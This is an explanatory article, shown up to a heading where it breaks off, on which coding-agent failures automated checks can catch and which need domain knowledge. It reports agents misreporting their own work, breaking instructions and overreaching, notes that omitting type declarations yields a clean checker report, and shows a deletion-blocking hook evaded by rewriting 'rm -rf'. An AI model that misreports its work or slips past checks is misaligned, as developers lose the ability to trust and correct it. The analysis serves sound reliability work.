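# Which failures of AI coding agents automated checks can catch, and which need domain judgement

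## What an automated check does and what domain judgement adds

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that reads and edits the files in a software project and runs commands until it has completed a programming task. A developer types a request in ordinary language and gets back a change to the code, often across many files. Some of these changes contain mistakes that a computer can find in milliseconds, but others run without an error message and pass every test even though they do something wrong, such as charging customers the wrong price.

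An automated check accepts or rejects an output or an action without a person deciding the case. Software teams used these checks long before coding agents existed, but they now rely on them more because agents produce changes faster than people can read them. How far a check can replace a person who knows the business depends on the kind of fault and on what the code can be compared with.

### A session, and where a check can stand

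A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, which developers call the harness, turns some of that text into actions. The harness includes the model's tools, instruction files, permissions and checks. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the centre of OpenAI's harness. The harness sends the model a prompt with the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The cycle ends when the model returns a message with no tool call, so "finished" means only that the model has stopped requesting tools, not that its change works.

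Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a typical bug fix as running the tests, reading the error output, finding and reading the relevant files, editing them, and running the tests again. That last step is a check, but the model's output determines whether it happens. In the experiments reported in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), only 6.2–13.6% of the turns in which an agent edited a file were followed by a recognised checking command before the next edit or the end of the run. This measure somewhat understates checking, since an agent that makes ten edits and then runs the whole test suite once scores 10%. Still, a developer who wants a check to run every time can't rely on the model to run it.

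The alternative is a hook, a command that users attach to a fixed point in the cycle. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) point out in *YUL* that a hook runs regardless of what text the model produces, whereas an instruction in a prompt can't guarantee that a command will run. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists several dozen points for Claude Code. Three matter most here: before a tool call, when a hook can block the call; after a tool call has succeeded; and when the model finishes responding.

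*Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) recommends scheduling checks by speed and cost. Fast checks, such as quick tests and linters (programs that scan code for suspect patterns and style violations), should run before an agent's change enters the shared code. Slower checks can run afterwards, such as mutation testing, which plants small faults in the code to find out whether the tests catch them.

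What a check can do depends on when it runs. A check that runs before a command can prevent a deletion, but it can examine only the text of the command. A check that runs at the end can examine the whole change, but by then the files may be gone. Claude Code can restore files that the agent edited, but according to Anthropic it can't undo an action on a remote database or a deployment.

### The three parts of a check

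It helps to take any check apart into what it observes, what it compares that with, and what it does on a mismatch.

Anthropic's hooks documentation gives a simple example of an automated check. Before the agent runs a shell command, a short script searches the command's text for `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything inside it without asking for confirmation. If the script finds those characters, it returns "deny", and the harness blocks the command and passes the reason back to the model. Because the script only compares the text with a pattern that a developer wrote, it misses `rm -r -f`, which deletes the same folder. In that case the script returns no decision and the harness falls back on its ordinary permission rules.

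YUL, the system that Sharma and colleagues built, makes a richer comparison. Most software depends on packages that other people publish, and a project lists them in a file called a manifest. When an agent is about to write to the manifest, YUL intercepts the write, extracts each package name and version, and looks them up in the public registry for that programming language. If a package doesn't exist there, or the listed version is out of date, YUL blocks the write and returns a message with the correction. One of the examples is an invented package called `numpyfast`. Invented names are dangerous because an attacker can register one and publish malicious code under it. (An existence check would then accept the name, so this comparison protects only until the attacker gets there.)

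Sharma and colleagues ran 60 programming tasks three times each with Claude Opus 5.5. Without the check, the agent declared an outdated version in 42 of 146 valid runs. With the check, it initially did so about as often, in 42 of 144 runs, but 39 of those runs ended on the latest release. Nobody on the project had to write down the latest versions, because the registry already held them.

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents obey the policies of the projects they work on, divides its checks into those that examine the output, the difference between before and after, or the agent's trajectory, meaning the sequence of actions it took. People audited a sample of 150 checks, of which 119 were output checks. Trajectory checks can find problems that the finished code doesn't show. For example, the harness in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) detects when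 an agent keeps repeating a failing command or keeps reading files without editing anything, and then applies a fixed response.

Checks also differ in what happens after they find a mismatch. The code-generating system in *Discovery Agents for Real-Time Analytics* (2026) sorts problems by severity: an error stops the generated code, a warning lets it run with a caveat, and a rejection can trigger a new attempt with the findings attached. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that a review can record a rejection without blocking the change. In that case, the check may not prevent any failures, even if it is always right.

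Most problems arise in the middle step, the comparison. Some comparisons are exact, so the same input always gives the same verdict. In others, a second language model reads the code and judges it against written criteria. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) arranges the options on a five-level ladder, from top to bottom: exact assertions; rules such as linters and schemas (machine-readable descriptions of the fields and values data may have); tests and trial deployments; a model as judge; and a person who approves the work, which it classes as supervision rather than a check. The ladder is a sensible proposal about how far to trust each mechanism, but it ranks only the methods of comparison, and even an exact assertion will reject correct output every time if its expected value is wrong.

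In one run from Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an agent running the model MiniMax-M2.5 had to produce files describing a network, with its connections pointing in a required direction. The agent opened the files and checked the number of rows, but it never compared the directions with the task, and it failed. When given an added instruction to verify the result, it went back to the direction requirement, corrected the files and passed.

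### Misses and false alarms

A check can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a fault that the check accepts. A false alarm is a correct item that it rejects. Two ratios describe how a check performs:

- detection rate = faulty items rejected ÷ all faulty items
- precision = faulty items rejected ÷ all items rejected

The detection rate falls with every miss, and precision falls with every false alarm. Jarmak works through a case with 40 defective items and 80 sound ones. A check flags 32 of the defective items and 12 of the sound ones. It misses 8 defective items, so its detection rate is 32/40, or 80%. Its false alarm rate is 12/80, or 15%. Of the 44 items it flags, 32 are defective, so its precision is about 73%.

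These numbers look respectable, but they depend heavily on a third of the items being defective. If only 20 in every 1,000 changes were faulty and the check behaved exactly as before, it would catch 16 of the 20 but also flag 147 of the 980 sound changes (15%). Precision would drop to 16/163, roughly 10%, so developers investigating the alarms would find nothing wrong about nine times out of ten. After a week of this, developers tend to stop investigating. Overall accuracy doesn't help either, because a check that accepted every change would be right about 98% of the time. A detection rate is therefore of little use in deciding whether a check is worth running unless the false-alarm rate and the share of faulty items are also given.

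All of these ratios also depend on somebody having already established which items are faulty, which can be hard. Sharma and colleagues found that agents sometimes list an older version of a package on purpose, because the latest release is incompatible with something else in the project. A check that blocks the older version has caught a fault if versions are judged against the registry, but has raised a false alarm if they are judged by what the project needs. Somebody who understands the project has to say which it is, so Jarmak wants experts in the field to define what counts as a defect before anyone measures an automated grader against those definitions.

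### One discount, five faults

We can compare the different kinds of check with a small example. An online shop gives its coding agent a ticket (a written request in the team's task list) to take 10% off baskets over £40.

The example adapts one from DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University. The group built more than 15 applications with five coding agents and similar tools, and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. One pattern was code that runs without errors but gets a business rule wrong. In DAPLab's example, the rule was 10% off orders over $40, but the faulty code took 10% off each item over $40. The tests date from November 2025 and the models have changed a lot since, so the results don't show how often a current agent would make this mistake.

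Here is a short program in the language Python that does what the ticket requests:

```python
def basket_price(items):
    total = sum(item.price for item in items)
    if total > 40:
        total = total * 0.9
    return total
```

Now take five faulty versions.

| Version | The fault | What a check has to compare the code with |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The brackets don't balance | The grammar of the programming language |
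| (b) | The code calls a function that doesn't exist | The functions that the project and its packages define |
| (c) | The function returns the price as text instead of a number | A declaration of what type of value the function must return |
| (d) | The discount applies to each item over £40, not to the basket | The rule in the ticket, in a form that gives the right price for a given basket |
| (e) | The code follows the ticket, but the company never discounts gift cards and nobody has written this down | The company's actual practice |

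Version (e), the program printed above, violates no standard that the agent could have read. If a careful tester works out the expected prices from the ticket, the code passes the tests, which is a miss. If a developer who has been at the company for years then writes a version that leaves gift cards at full price, the same tests reject it as soon as a discounted basket contains a gift card, which is a false alarm. The tests compare prices correctly in both cases, but the expected prices are wrong.

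Programmers would call the unbalanced brackets a syntactic fault, which shows in the form of the code, and the per-item discount a semantic one, which shows only when someone compares what the code does with what people wanted. That distinction explains part of the difficulty, and the rest depends on where the entries in the table's right-hand column come from. Python's grammar and the lists of functions in published packages exist before anyone thinks of a discount. A type declaration exists if a programmer wrote one. The ticket exists, but someone still has to turn its sentence into prices for particular baskets. The gift-card rule is unwritten, and only people who work at the shop know it.

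Domain judgement means making decisions based on knowledge of the field, the business or the users that is not in the repository (the project's store of files) or the task. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* describes what an agent lacks compared with an experienced colleague, including memory of the organisation and a sense of which conventions matter and which are just habit. It also concedes that no check can establish correctness if people never specified what they wanted.

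The agent often supplies the missing piece itself. In the method of *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an agent writes security software together with annotations (formal statements about the code), and separate tools check whether the code satisfies them. More commonly, an agent writes its own tests. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* reports that people who give their agents a lot of freedom mostly rely on such tests, plus some manual testing, and says this isn't good enough yet. In the discount example, a model that misreads the ticket and writes version (d) may well write tests that expect version (d)'s prices. The agent's tests also won't reveal the gift-card rule unless a document or person gives the agent a reason to suspect that the rule exists.

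Once someone at the shop writes the rule down, though, a program can easily check that gift cards stay at full price in every basket without that person's help, provided that the data mark which items are gift cards. So a check that needs an expert to write it may not need one each time it runs. For each kind of failure, the questions are which comparisons a machine can make alone and who supplies what it compares with.

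## How failures are sorted into syntactic and semantic

People who study coding agents often divide failures into syntactic and semantic ones. Different groups define the boundary differently, so the division is not a reliable guide to which failures a machine can catch. It also leaves open whether catching a failure requires knowledge of the business.

### Three meanings of "semantic"

A compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for a computer, works in stages. It first compares the text with the grammar of the language. It then checks whether every name refers to something that exists and whether the types of the values fit together, a stage that compiler writers call semantic analysis. To them, only version (a) of the shop's discount code, the one with unbalanced brackets, contains a syntax error. The call to a missing function in (b) and the price returned as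 text in (c) are semantic errors, although a computer can find both without any information about the shop. (Python makes neither check before the program runs, so developers who want them use a separate type checker.)

In the theory of computation, a property of a program is semantic if it depends only on the results the program computes, not on how the code is written. Giving the right price for every basket is one example. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can correctly decide whether every program has a given semantic property, unless all programs have it or none do. It is still possible to prove that a particular five-line function is correct, but a check meant for arbitrary code will sometimes miss a fault, raise a false alarm or fail to give an answer.

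Researchers who study agents often classify problems by how they are found. They call a problem semantic if finding it takes a person or a language model rather than a fixed rule. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 large programming tasks. Each task starts from a written proposal for a new feature and is paired with the code that the project's developers later wrote for it. To build the benchmark, the researchers matched the sections of each proposal with the code that implemented them. They tested the matches with 28 "static" rules, which a program applies, and eight "semantic" rules, which a language model applies. For example, the program confirms that each quotation occurs word for word in the proposal, and the model judges whether the code implements the section. But the program and then the model both check for headings that are missing from the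 match. The same fault therefore falls under both labels, which only describe how it was checked for.

For choosing checks, it is more useful to sort failures by what must be compared to detect them. From here on, a syntactic failure is one that a check can detect from the form of the output or action, by comparing it with a fixed grammar, schema or rule. A semantic failure is one that a person or program can detect only by comparing what the output means or does with what people wanted. By these definitions, (a), (b) and (c) are syntactic, contrary to the compiler writers' usage, while the per-item discount in (d) and the discounted gift cards in (e) are semantic.

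A crash can be either syntactic or semantic. Suppose the discount function crashed on an empty basket. The failure is syntactic if a type checker could have found the problem in the source code, and semantic if the problem appears only when the program runs, even though anyone can tell that the program shouldn't crash.

### Form, meaning and expertise

It is tempting to conclude that machines can deal with syntactic failures and that experts have to deal with semantic ones. But whether a failure shows in the form or only in the meaning is a separate question from whether it takes domain knowledge to detect it. All four combinations occur:

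| | No domain knowledge needed | Domain knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shows in the form | The brackets in the discount function don't balance | A hospital's medicine record gives a dose of 5 without a unit |
| Shows only in the meaning | A function that should add up the basket leaves out the last item | The discount applies to gift cards, which the company never discounts |

The missing basket item is an off-by-one error, a very common bug in which a loop stops one step too early or too late. For a basket with items at £10, £20 and £30, the function returns £30. The code is grammatical and returns a number, which is the correct type, so neither a parser nor a type checker will report an error. But a tester or a language model that writes tests can find the fault using only the ticket and some arithmetic.

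In the hospital example, the record is well formed as data. Somebody who works with medicines knows that staff measure some drugs in milligrams and others in micrograms, and that confusing the two changes the dose by a factor of a thousand. A programmer without that knowledge might define a record with only a drug and a number. Once the definition requires a unit, a program can reject any record that lacks one. It will still accept "microgram" where the doctor meant "milligram", because it checks only that the record contains a permitted unit.

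This is why the right-hand column of the table needs care. Knowledge needed to write a check is different from knowledge needed to run it:

- Checking for balanced brackets takes no knowledge of the field at either point.
- The unit check takes a pharmacist's knowledge once, when somebody writes the rule.
- A rule that a pharmacist must approve every change to the dosing code takes a minute to set up and contains nothing about medicine, but it takes a pharmacist every time it applies.

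Once somebody at the shop has written down the gift-card rule, a test can check it, as with the unit check. The failure is still semantic because the test has to run the code and compare prices.

Suppose an expert needs two hours to turn a rule into a check, and would otherwise spend ten minutes looking for that fault in every change. After twelve changes, the check has saved as much time as it took to write. This estimate somewhat overstates the benefit, because a person looking for one fault may notice others, and somebody has to update the rule when the business changes. Even so, when an agent produces dozens of changes a day, writing the check takes much less expert time than reviewing every change for that fault.

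DAPLab, the Columbia group, sorted its failures into nine patterns that don't keep these questions apart, so a single pattern can include faults that need different remedies. The rule about orders over $40 already existed in words, so anyone who could read it could work out the right price. The gift-card fault would go under the same pattern, wrong business rules, but careful reading wouldn't help there. A developer could add a test to prevent the first fault but would have to talk to the shop's staff to prevent the second.

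### Failures before and after the program starts

Some researchers sort failures by when they occur. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, asked 16 language models to write whole Python projects from short descriptions. The models wrote each repository in one pass, without agent tools, so they couldn't run and correct their code. The researchers analysed 446 of the repositories and more than 4,500 test logs, and put each failed case into one category. In 17.2% of failed cases, the repository couldn't load or build properly, so the tests never started. In the other 82.8%, the tests started, but the code gave wrong results or failed for other reasons, such as crashes and timeouts.

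The 82.8% includes some failures that aren't semantic, so the split between syntactic and semantic failures isn't 17% to 83%. It does include semantic failures such as DeepSeek-V3's version of a Markdown converter, which turns lightly marked-up text into web pages. The converter ran without trouble but altered some formatting tags that it should have left alone. GPT-4o's version of Folium, a library for drawing maps, is also included. It got as far as running but crashed because it lacked a method called `add_to`. This is much the same fault as a call to a function that doesn't exist, and a tool could find it without running anything by comparing the calls with the library's definitions.

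Pan and colleagues also tested whether repairing start-up failures helps, by giving GPT-5.2 an extra step that patched missing dependencies and build files. The model's projects passed 40.2% of the functional tests with this step and 41.8% without it. The test covered only one model and the difference is small, but the result fits the idea that most of the problems had other causes.

*SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou et al., 2026) found nearly the reverse. Each of its 30 tasks requires an agent to build and start a complete business application, such as a billing system or a help desk, from a requirements document that averages 4,363 lines. The highest score, from Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, was 20.68%. The researchers examined 480 "capability units" from two agents to find where the work failed. In 63.5% of the units, the application never ran stably. In another 32.1%, it was accessible on the surface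 but structurally incomplete. Incomplete business logic was the main obstacle in only 3.8%.

The agents may still have got business rules such as pricing wrong, because those errors can't show up in an application that won't start. The percentages imply that about 459 units failed early and 21 got further. Business logic was the main obstacle in about 18 of those 21. Twenty-one units are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how an early failure can hide later errors. The benchmark's scoring can hide them too, because when a check fails, the scoring program skips every check that depends on it and awards no points for those either.

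Not all the early failures are syntactic, either. An application may fail to start because a package is missing, which is visible in the form of the code, or because two components make incompatible assumptions about the data, which may show only when they run together. People can notice any of these failures without knowing anything about billing, so they all belong in the left-hand column of the table, though not all in its top row.

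### Rules that depend on a known solution

Peng and colleagues tried to find out why agents failed as well as when. They tested 28 agents, each a model paired with a harness, on software systems averaging 2.4 million lines of code. The best agents solved 14% of the tasks. The researchers then searched the agents' logs for 24 kinds of mistake, using fixed rules for 18 of them and a language model as judge for the other six. Those six covered misunderstandings of the task, such as a missed constraint or a misjudged scope, and bad or abandoned plans.

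We can't conclude from this that rules would detect three quarters of failures in ordinary projects, because some of the rules use information that exists only because LoLBench is a benchmark. They use the original developers' solution, which the agent can't see, and the results of hidden tests. If the agent edited only some of the files in that solution, a rule flags missing context from other parts of the system. If it edited all of them and the tests still failed, a rule flags an incorrect patch. These rules can be simple because people had already solved the problem and written tests for it, but a team that asks an agent for a new feature has no finished solution to compare with. Other rules would work on any project. For example, a program can easily notice that an agent retried a failed action without changing anything, or made a final edit and ran no test afterwards.

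Even with the solution available, a rule produces only a candidate explanation. An agent could have reached the right behaviour by editing different files, and the benchmark's tests deliberately allow for that. One failed task can also have several candidates, so Peng and colleagues divide the blame between them. A high-confidence candidate counts as 1.0, a medium-confidence one as 0.6, and a low-confidence one doesn't count at all. The weight of each candidate is

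weight = its confidence ÷ the total confidence of all candidates for that task

Suppose a task has a high-confidence finding that the agent missed some relevant files, a medium-confidence finding that it didn't test its last edit, and a medium-confidence verdict that it misjudged the scope. Their weights add up to 2.2, so the missed files get about 45% of the blame and the other two get about 27% each.

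On this measure, failure to find all the relevant code was the largest group, with 30.9 units of blame for the average agent, where one failed task is one unit. Across all 28 agents, the six kinds of mistake that the judge handled account for about 12% of the blame. That figure measures the blame given to visible misunderstandings and bad plans, not to all semantic failures. An incorrect patch is also a semantic failure in the sense used here, because the code does the wrong thing, but the rules handled it instead of the judge.

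The sorting also depends on what the judge can observe. With Claude Opus 5 as the model, the judge assigned about 16% of the blame to misunderstanding and planning in Claude Code, but less than 2% in mini-SWE-agent, a simpler harness. The agents may have behaved differently, but differences between the logs could also explain part of the gap, because Peng and colleagues instructed the judge to cite specific steps from the log and to lower its confidence when the agent's reasoning was hidden. They leave a systematic comparison with human labels to future work.

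### What developers object to

Benchmarks leave out the developer, who may want something other than what the task description asks for. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions in which developers used coding agents for their own work. A language model searched the conversations for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. A second pass removed nearly half of these candidates for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine. The shares below add up to more than 100% because an episode can have more than one label.

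| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| It misreported its own work, for example by claiming that a broken feature worked | 22.6% |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| It misdiagnosed the state of the project | 11.6% |
| It did more than the developer had requested | 10.2% |
| It ran a malformed command or made a similar operating error | 2.9% |

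Only the last row is almost purely syntactic, though it includes some well-formed commands aimed at the wrong target. The row for faulty code covers both logical and syntactic errors, so it can't be split into semantic and syntactic failures.

Some of the instructions that agents broke are easier to check automatically than others. An instruction never to run a certain destructive command is easy to turn into a rule on the command's text. An instruction to keep the code minimal is much harder, because somebody has to decide what counts as minimal. In both cases, the developer had already stated what they wanted, but nothing compared the agent's action with it in time.

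The closest figure for failures that depended on knowledge only the developer had comes from the misread requests. Tang and colleagues trace 44.1% of these to an ambiguous or incomplete instruction, or roughly 12% of all episodes. In one example, the developer asked for pagination and wanted numbered pages, but the agent built a page that keeps loading more items as the user scrolls. Both are reasonable readings of the request. An automated check could have rejected the scrolling page only if someone had first specified numbered pages.

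These figures leave out failures at both ends of the range. Developers don't complain in the conversation when the agent sees an error message and fixes its own typing mistake, or when it gives a discount on gift cards and nobody notices for six months. Tang and colleagues point out that developers also fix small faults by hand without mentioning them.

### Why the shares differ

Task size probably explains much of the difference between the 17.2% that never started in Pan and colleagues' experiment and the 63.5% that never ran stably in SaaSBench. The projects in Pan and colleagues' experiment were mostly libraries and small tools, whereas a business application needs a database, a server, a user interface and a login system all running together. If each part of an application starts correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, an application with ten parts starts about 60% of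 the time, and one with twenty parts about 36%. Real components don't fail independently, but the chance that everything works still tends to fall as the number of parts grows.

Being able to run code didn't make up for this. Ren and colleagues' agents could start the application, read the errors and try again, which Pan and colleagues' models couldn't do. Some stopped too early. In the OpenHands harness, GPT-5.4 averaged only 36 steps and scored 7.44%. Others continued without making progress, such as MiniMax M2.7, which took 279 steps and scored 6.78%.

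The same model can also have a different mix of failures depending on how much the task description reveals. Pan and colleagues told their models which modules and packages the finished project should contain. When they withheld this on one project, GPT-5.2's score on the functional tests fell from 67% to 17%, mainly because the tests couldn't find the code under the expected names. In LoLBench, adding a list of files and interfaces taken from the developers' solution raised the success rate of Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code from 14% to 34%.

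The choice of model seems to matter less for the share that never starts, at least in Pan and colleagues' data, where it was usually between 15% and 20%. The models differed more in whether code that did start crashed or produced wrong results. Tang and colleagues found that the rate of objections per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Faulty code and misdiagnosed projects made up a shrinking share of the remaining episodes, while failures to follow instructions and misreported work made up a growing share. Older lists of failures may therefore give too much weight to coding errors.

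The types of failure also varied by setting. Faulty code appeared in 22.9% of the episodes from agents built into a code editor, but in only 8.5% of those from agents run from a command line. Agents broke instructions in 32.3% of the editor episodes and 49.5% of the command-line episodes. Tang and colleagues used the same categories and labelling model for both groups, so different definitions can't explain these differences. However, the groups differed in their agents and kinds of work.

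The shares also depend on who sorts the failures. Pan and colleagues report no measure of agreement between the people who labelled their failures. In Tang and colleagues' study, two researchers independently labelled the same 100 episodes. They chose exactly the same labels for what went wrong 79% of the time, but agreed on the cause only 65% of the time. The language model that labelled the full set matched their reconciled labels 84% of the time for what went wrong and 72% for the cause. None of these figures corrects for agreement by chance.

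The lower agreement on causes makes it harder to know how many failures need domain judgement, because that count depends on whether the cause was missing knowledge or knowledge the agent had and ignored. In Tang and colleagues' labels, 26.9% of the episodes have no cause that can be identified from the conversation. A team that wants a figure for its own project would do better to have two people who know the business sort the same sample of failures and compare their answers before counting.

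## Schemas, compilers and type checkers

Syntactic failures are the easiest to catch automatically because there is already a standard to check against, such as a schema, a language's grammar, or the definitions in the project's own files. Which failures these checks stop depends on how much of what people wanted is written into that standard.

### Validating data against a schema

Coding agents write a lot of structured data, such as configuration files and the arguments of tool calls. Much of it is in JSON, a text format with named fields. Suppose an agent sets up a program that simulates the air in a warehouse and has to record the starting temperature. A developer has written this schema for the setting:

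```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["temperature"],
  "properties": {
    "temperature": {
      "type": "object",
      "required": ["value", "unit"],
      "properties": {
        "value": {"type": "number"},
        "unit": {"enum": ["K", "°C"]}
      }
    }
  }
}
```

A validator is a program that compares data with a schema. It makes roughly these comparisons:

| Step | What the validator does | A temperature that fails |
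|---|---|---|
| Parse | Reads the text as JSON | `{"value": 27, "unit": "K"` (no closing bracket) |
| Match fields | Looks for every required field | `{"value": 27}` |
| Check types | Compares each value with its declared type | `{"value": "27", "unit": "°C"}` (text, not a number) |
| Check permitted values | Compares values with lists (enumerations) and ranges | `{"value": 27, "unit": "kelvin"}` |

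A schema validator reports where each mismatch is, for example that `temperature.value` should be a number. The harness can pass this path back to the model, so the model can correct that field without searching the whole file.

By default, JSON Schema, the usual language for writing schemas, permits fields that the schema doesn't mention. If humidity is an optional setting and the agent misspells it as `humidty`, the validator reports no error and the simulation may run without the setting. Developers can catch such misspellings by explicitly forbidding unlisted fields.

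Now suppose the agent writes `{"value": 27, "unit": "K"}`. The engineer meant 27 °C, a warm day. 27 K is −246 °C, cold enough to freeze nitrogen solid, but the validator accepts it because the value is a number and the unit is on the list. A limit from general physics doesn't help either, since 27 K is above absolute zero. Someone who knows about warehouses can say that the air in one never falls below 200 K (−73 °C), and add a rule to the temperature's part of the schema:

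```json
"if": {"properties": {"unit": {"const": "K"}}},
"then": {"properties": {"value": {"minimum": 200}}}
```

The validator now rejects 27 K, but the rule holds only for this kind of simulation. In a model of a superconducting magnet, which may run at about 4 K, the same rule would reject every correct setting. The rule also misses the opposite error, 300 °C where 300 K was meant, until someone adds a maximum. If the agent writes 17 °C instead of 27 °C, no sensible range will catch it.

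Models often produce values that fit the schema but are wrong, at least when they extract information from documents. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema. Their scoring program validated each answer, then compared the value at every path with a reference answer. The model with the highest overall score, GPT-5.4, satisfied the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values matched the reference. In one wrong answer, a model described somebody as an "American country music artist" when the source supported only "country music artist".

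Exact matching exaggerates the gap somewhat. Singh and colleagues count "United States" as wrong when the reference answer is "American", and they mark down correct items listed in a different order. They also turned off the models' reasoning where they could. The percentages therefore don't measure how often a coding agent would write a wrong setting, but they show that a high rate of valid output is little evidence that the values are right.

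### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents a model from writing invalid output, which a validator can only detect afterwards. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and then choosing one. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes how, before each choice, the software masks the tokens that would break the schema. After `"value": `, the model can write a digit or a minus sign but not a quotation mark, so it can't give the temperature as text. *OmniStruct* (2025) points out that this can guarantee an answer that fits the schema, even from a model that hasn't fully understood the format instructions.

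Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks. Four of them broke the schema on one to three tasks each without constrained decoding, and none did with it. Some of the failures were completely fixed. For example, two models that had written the prices on a receipt as text wrote the same prices correctly as numbers under the constraint.

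In another task, the model had to call one function to search the web and another to send an email. Qwen3-0.6B called only the search, with or without constraints, and the output was valid because the schema required at least one call. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under one of Chavan's two constraint tools, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." A stricter schema could have required both calls, which would have fixed the missing call but perhaps produced more emails like Llama's. This was a small test with tasks Chavan designed, and larger models would probably make both calls, but the schema would accept an empty email from them too.

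Constrained decoding can even make a failure harder to notice. If a model can't tell from the task whether the warehouse temperature is in kelvin or Celsius, it might omit the unit when unconstrained, and the validator would report the omission. Constrained decoding forces it to write one of the two units, and a wrong choice triggers no error. One solution is to add "unknown" to the permitted units and have the harness stop for human input when it appears.

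The guarantee of valid output also has gaps. According to *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026), these methods ensure that the model can always complete what it has written so far, but not how long that will take. If the model reaches its length limit first, the output is cut off and invalid. Commercial providers also reject some schemas. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) reports 245 genuine rejections in tests with GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 132 of them because of limits on the schema's size or compilation. The test script then retried in a mode that requests JSON without enforcing the schema. A team whose harness does the same can lose the guarantee without noticing, so the validator is worth running even on constrained output.

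### What compilers and type checkers add

A schema describes one piece of data, whereas a compiler or type checker compares each part of a program with declarations elsewhere in the project, sometimes in files the agent never opened. It looks up every name, compares every function call with the function's signature (the arguments it takes and the type of value it returns), and tracks those types across files.

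For the shop's discount function, a programmer can declare the signature like this:

```python
def basket_price(items: list[Item]) -> float:
```

The tools now catch the unbalanced brackets in (a), the missing function in (b) and the price returned as text in (c). They miss the per-item discount in (d) and the discounted gift cards in (e), because both versions take a list of items and return a number.

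These results depend on the declaration. If the agent leaves out `-> float`, the price returned as text causes no conflict until other code uses it as a number. By default, mypy, a widely used type checker for Python, doesn't check the body of a function that has no type declarations at all. An agent can therefore get a clean report by leaving out type declarations.

Type checkers are especially useful when a change affects many files. For example, if an agent changes `basket_price` to return a currency along with the price, a type checker in a project with full type declarations lists every place that still treats the result as a plain number, including code that no test runs.

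Programmers can also put some domain knowledge into types. With separate types for kelvin and Celsius, the type checker rejects code that passes a Celsius temperature to a function that expects kelvin. But somebody has to label the number correctly where it enters the program. If the agent labels a reading of 27 °C as 27 kelvin, the type checker accepts it wherever the program expects kelvin.

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) describes a method that combines type checking with constrained decoding. For each token the model proposes, the software tests whether the program so far could still become well-typed. If it couldn't, the software discards the token and draws another. Checking types as well as grammar matters because most compilation failures are type errors, according to earlier work the paper cites.

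*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which the small model Gemma 2 2B translated a Python program into TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. The model called `split`, which cuts a text into pieces, without an argument. Python allows this but TypeScript doesn't, and constraining the output to well-typed code led the model to supply a space. The program then compiles, but its results differ from the original's for any text with a double space. Python's `split` without an argument treats several spaces in a row as a single gap, while splitting at each space in TypeScript leaves empty pieces between them. *AGDecode* (2026) notes that type constraints guarantee only that a program is well typed.

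### Names that the compiler doesn't look up

Some names in a program refer to things outside the code, such as columns in a database or settings on a server. An ordinary compiler can't check whether these things exist, because it doesn't read their definitions.

*AgentX* (2026) describes a system of agents that proposes and programs changes to the recommendations in Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. Its coding agent sometimes invented data fields, such as "author live cpm boost", which sounds like a real property of an item but wasn't in the data. Code with a wrong field name could compile and then read meaningless values. The agent also invented operators in the company's special-purpose language for ranking rules.

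The AgentX team dealt with both problems by making the lists of real names available. The agent must now query the data schema before it reads a field, and a checker compares every operator and its arguments with the registered ones. In the example, the query leads to the correct field. *AgentX* gives only examples, with no count of invented names before and after the change, so we don't know how much the tools helped. Its scoring formula for code quality gives invented fields the largest weight, 22%, but that reflects how harmful the team considers them, not how often they occur.

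These are still syntactic failures. Checking whether a field exists requires only a comparison that the compiler wasn't making, not knowledge of what makes a good recommendation.

Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, looked for similar gaps in more ordinary software. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 336 solutions to 60 tasks from ten open-source projects. They built a detector that compares the code with the project's configuration files, package lists, data models and web routes. It reported 67 "structural failures" in 42 solutions. Type checkers, tests, security scanners and searches for suspicious text patterns missed 65 of them. Type checking found the other two, both functions that could finish without returning the value they declared.

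Twelve of the failures involved settings. A line such as `os.environ["PAYMENT_KEY"]` reads the setting `PAYMENT_KEY` from the program's environment. The type checker can confirm that the result will be text, but it doesn't check whether the setting is defined. If it isn't, the program crashes when it reaches that line.

The figure of 65 out of 67 shows how little Mothukuri and Parizi's detector overlaps with standard tools, not what share of all structural failures those tools miss. All 67 failures came from their detector, which they designed to cover what existing tools leave out. No one knows how many failures it missed. Mothukuri and Parizi checked 20 of the 67 findings by hand and confirmed them all. They did not independently check the other 47, but they removed patterns of false alarm from the detector as they found them.

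They also left out package installation, which would have caught up to three of the failures. Both models date from 2024, and current agents can run their code and detect some of these crashes. But the gap between code and configuration remains, because it comes from what the tools compare.

### When the missing piece is somewhere else

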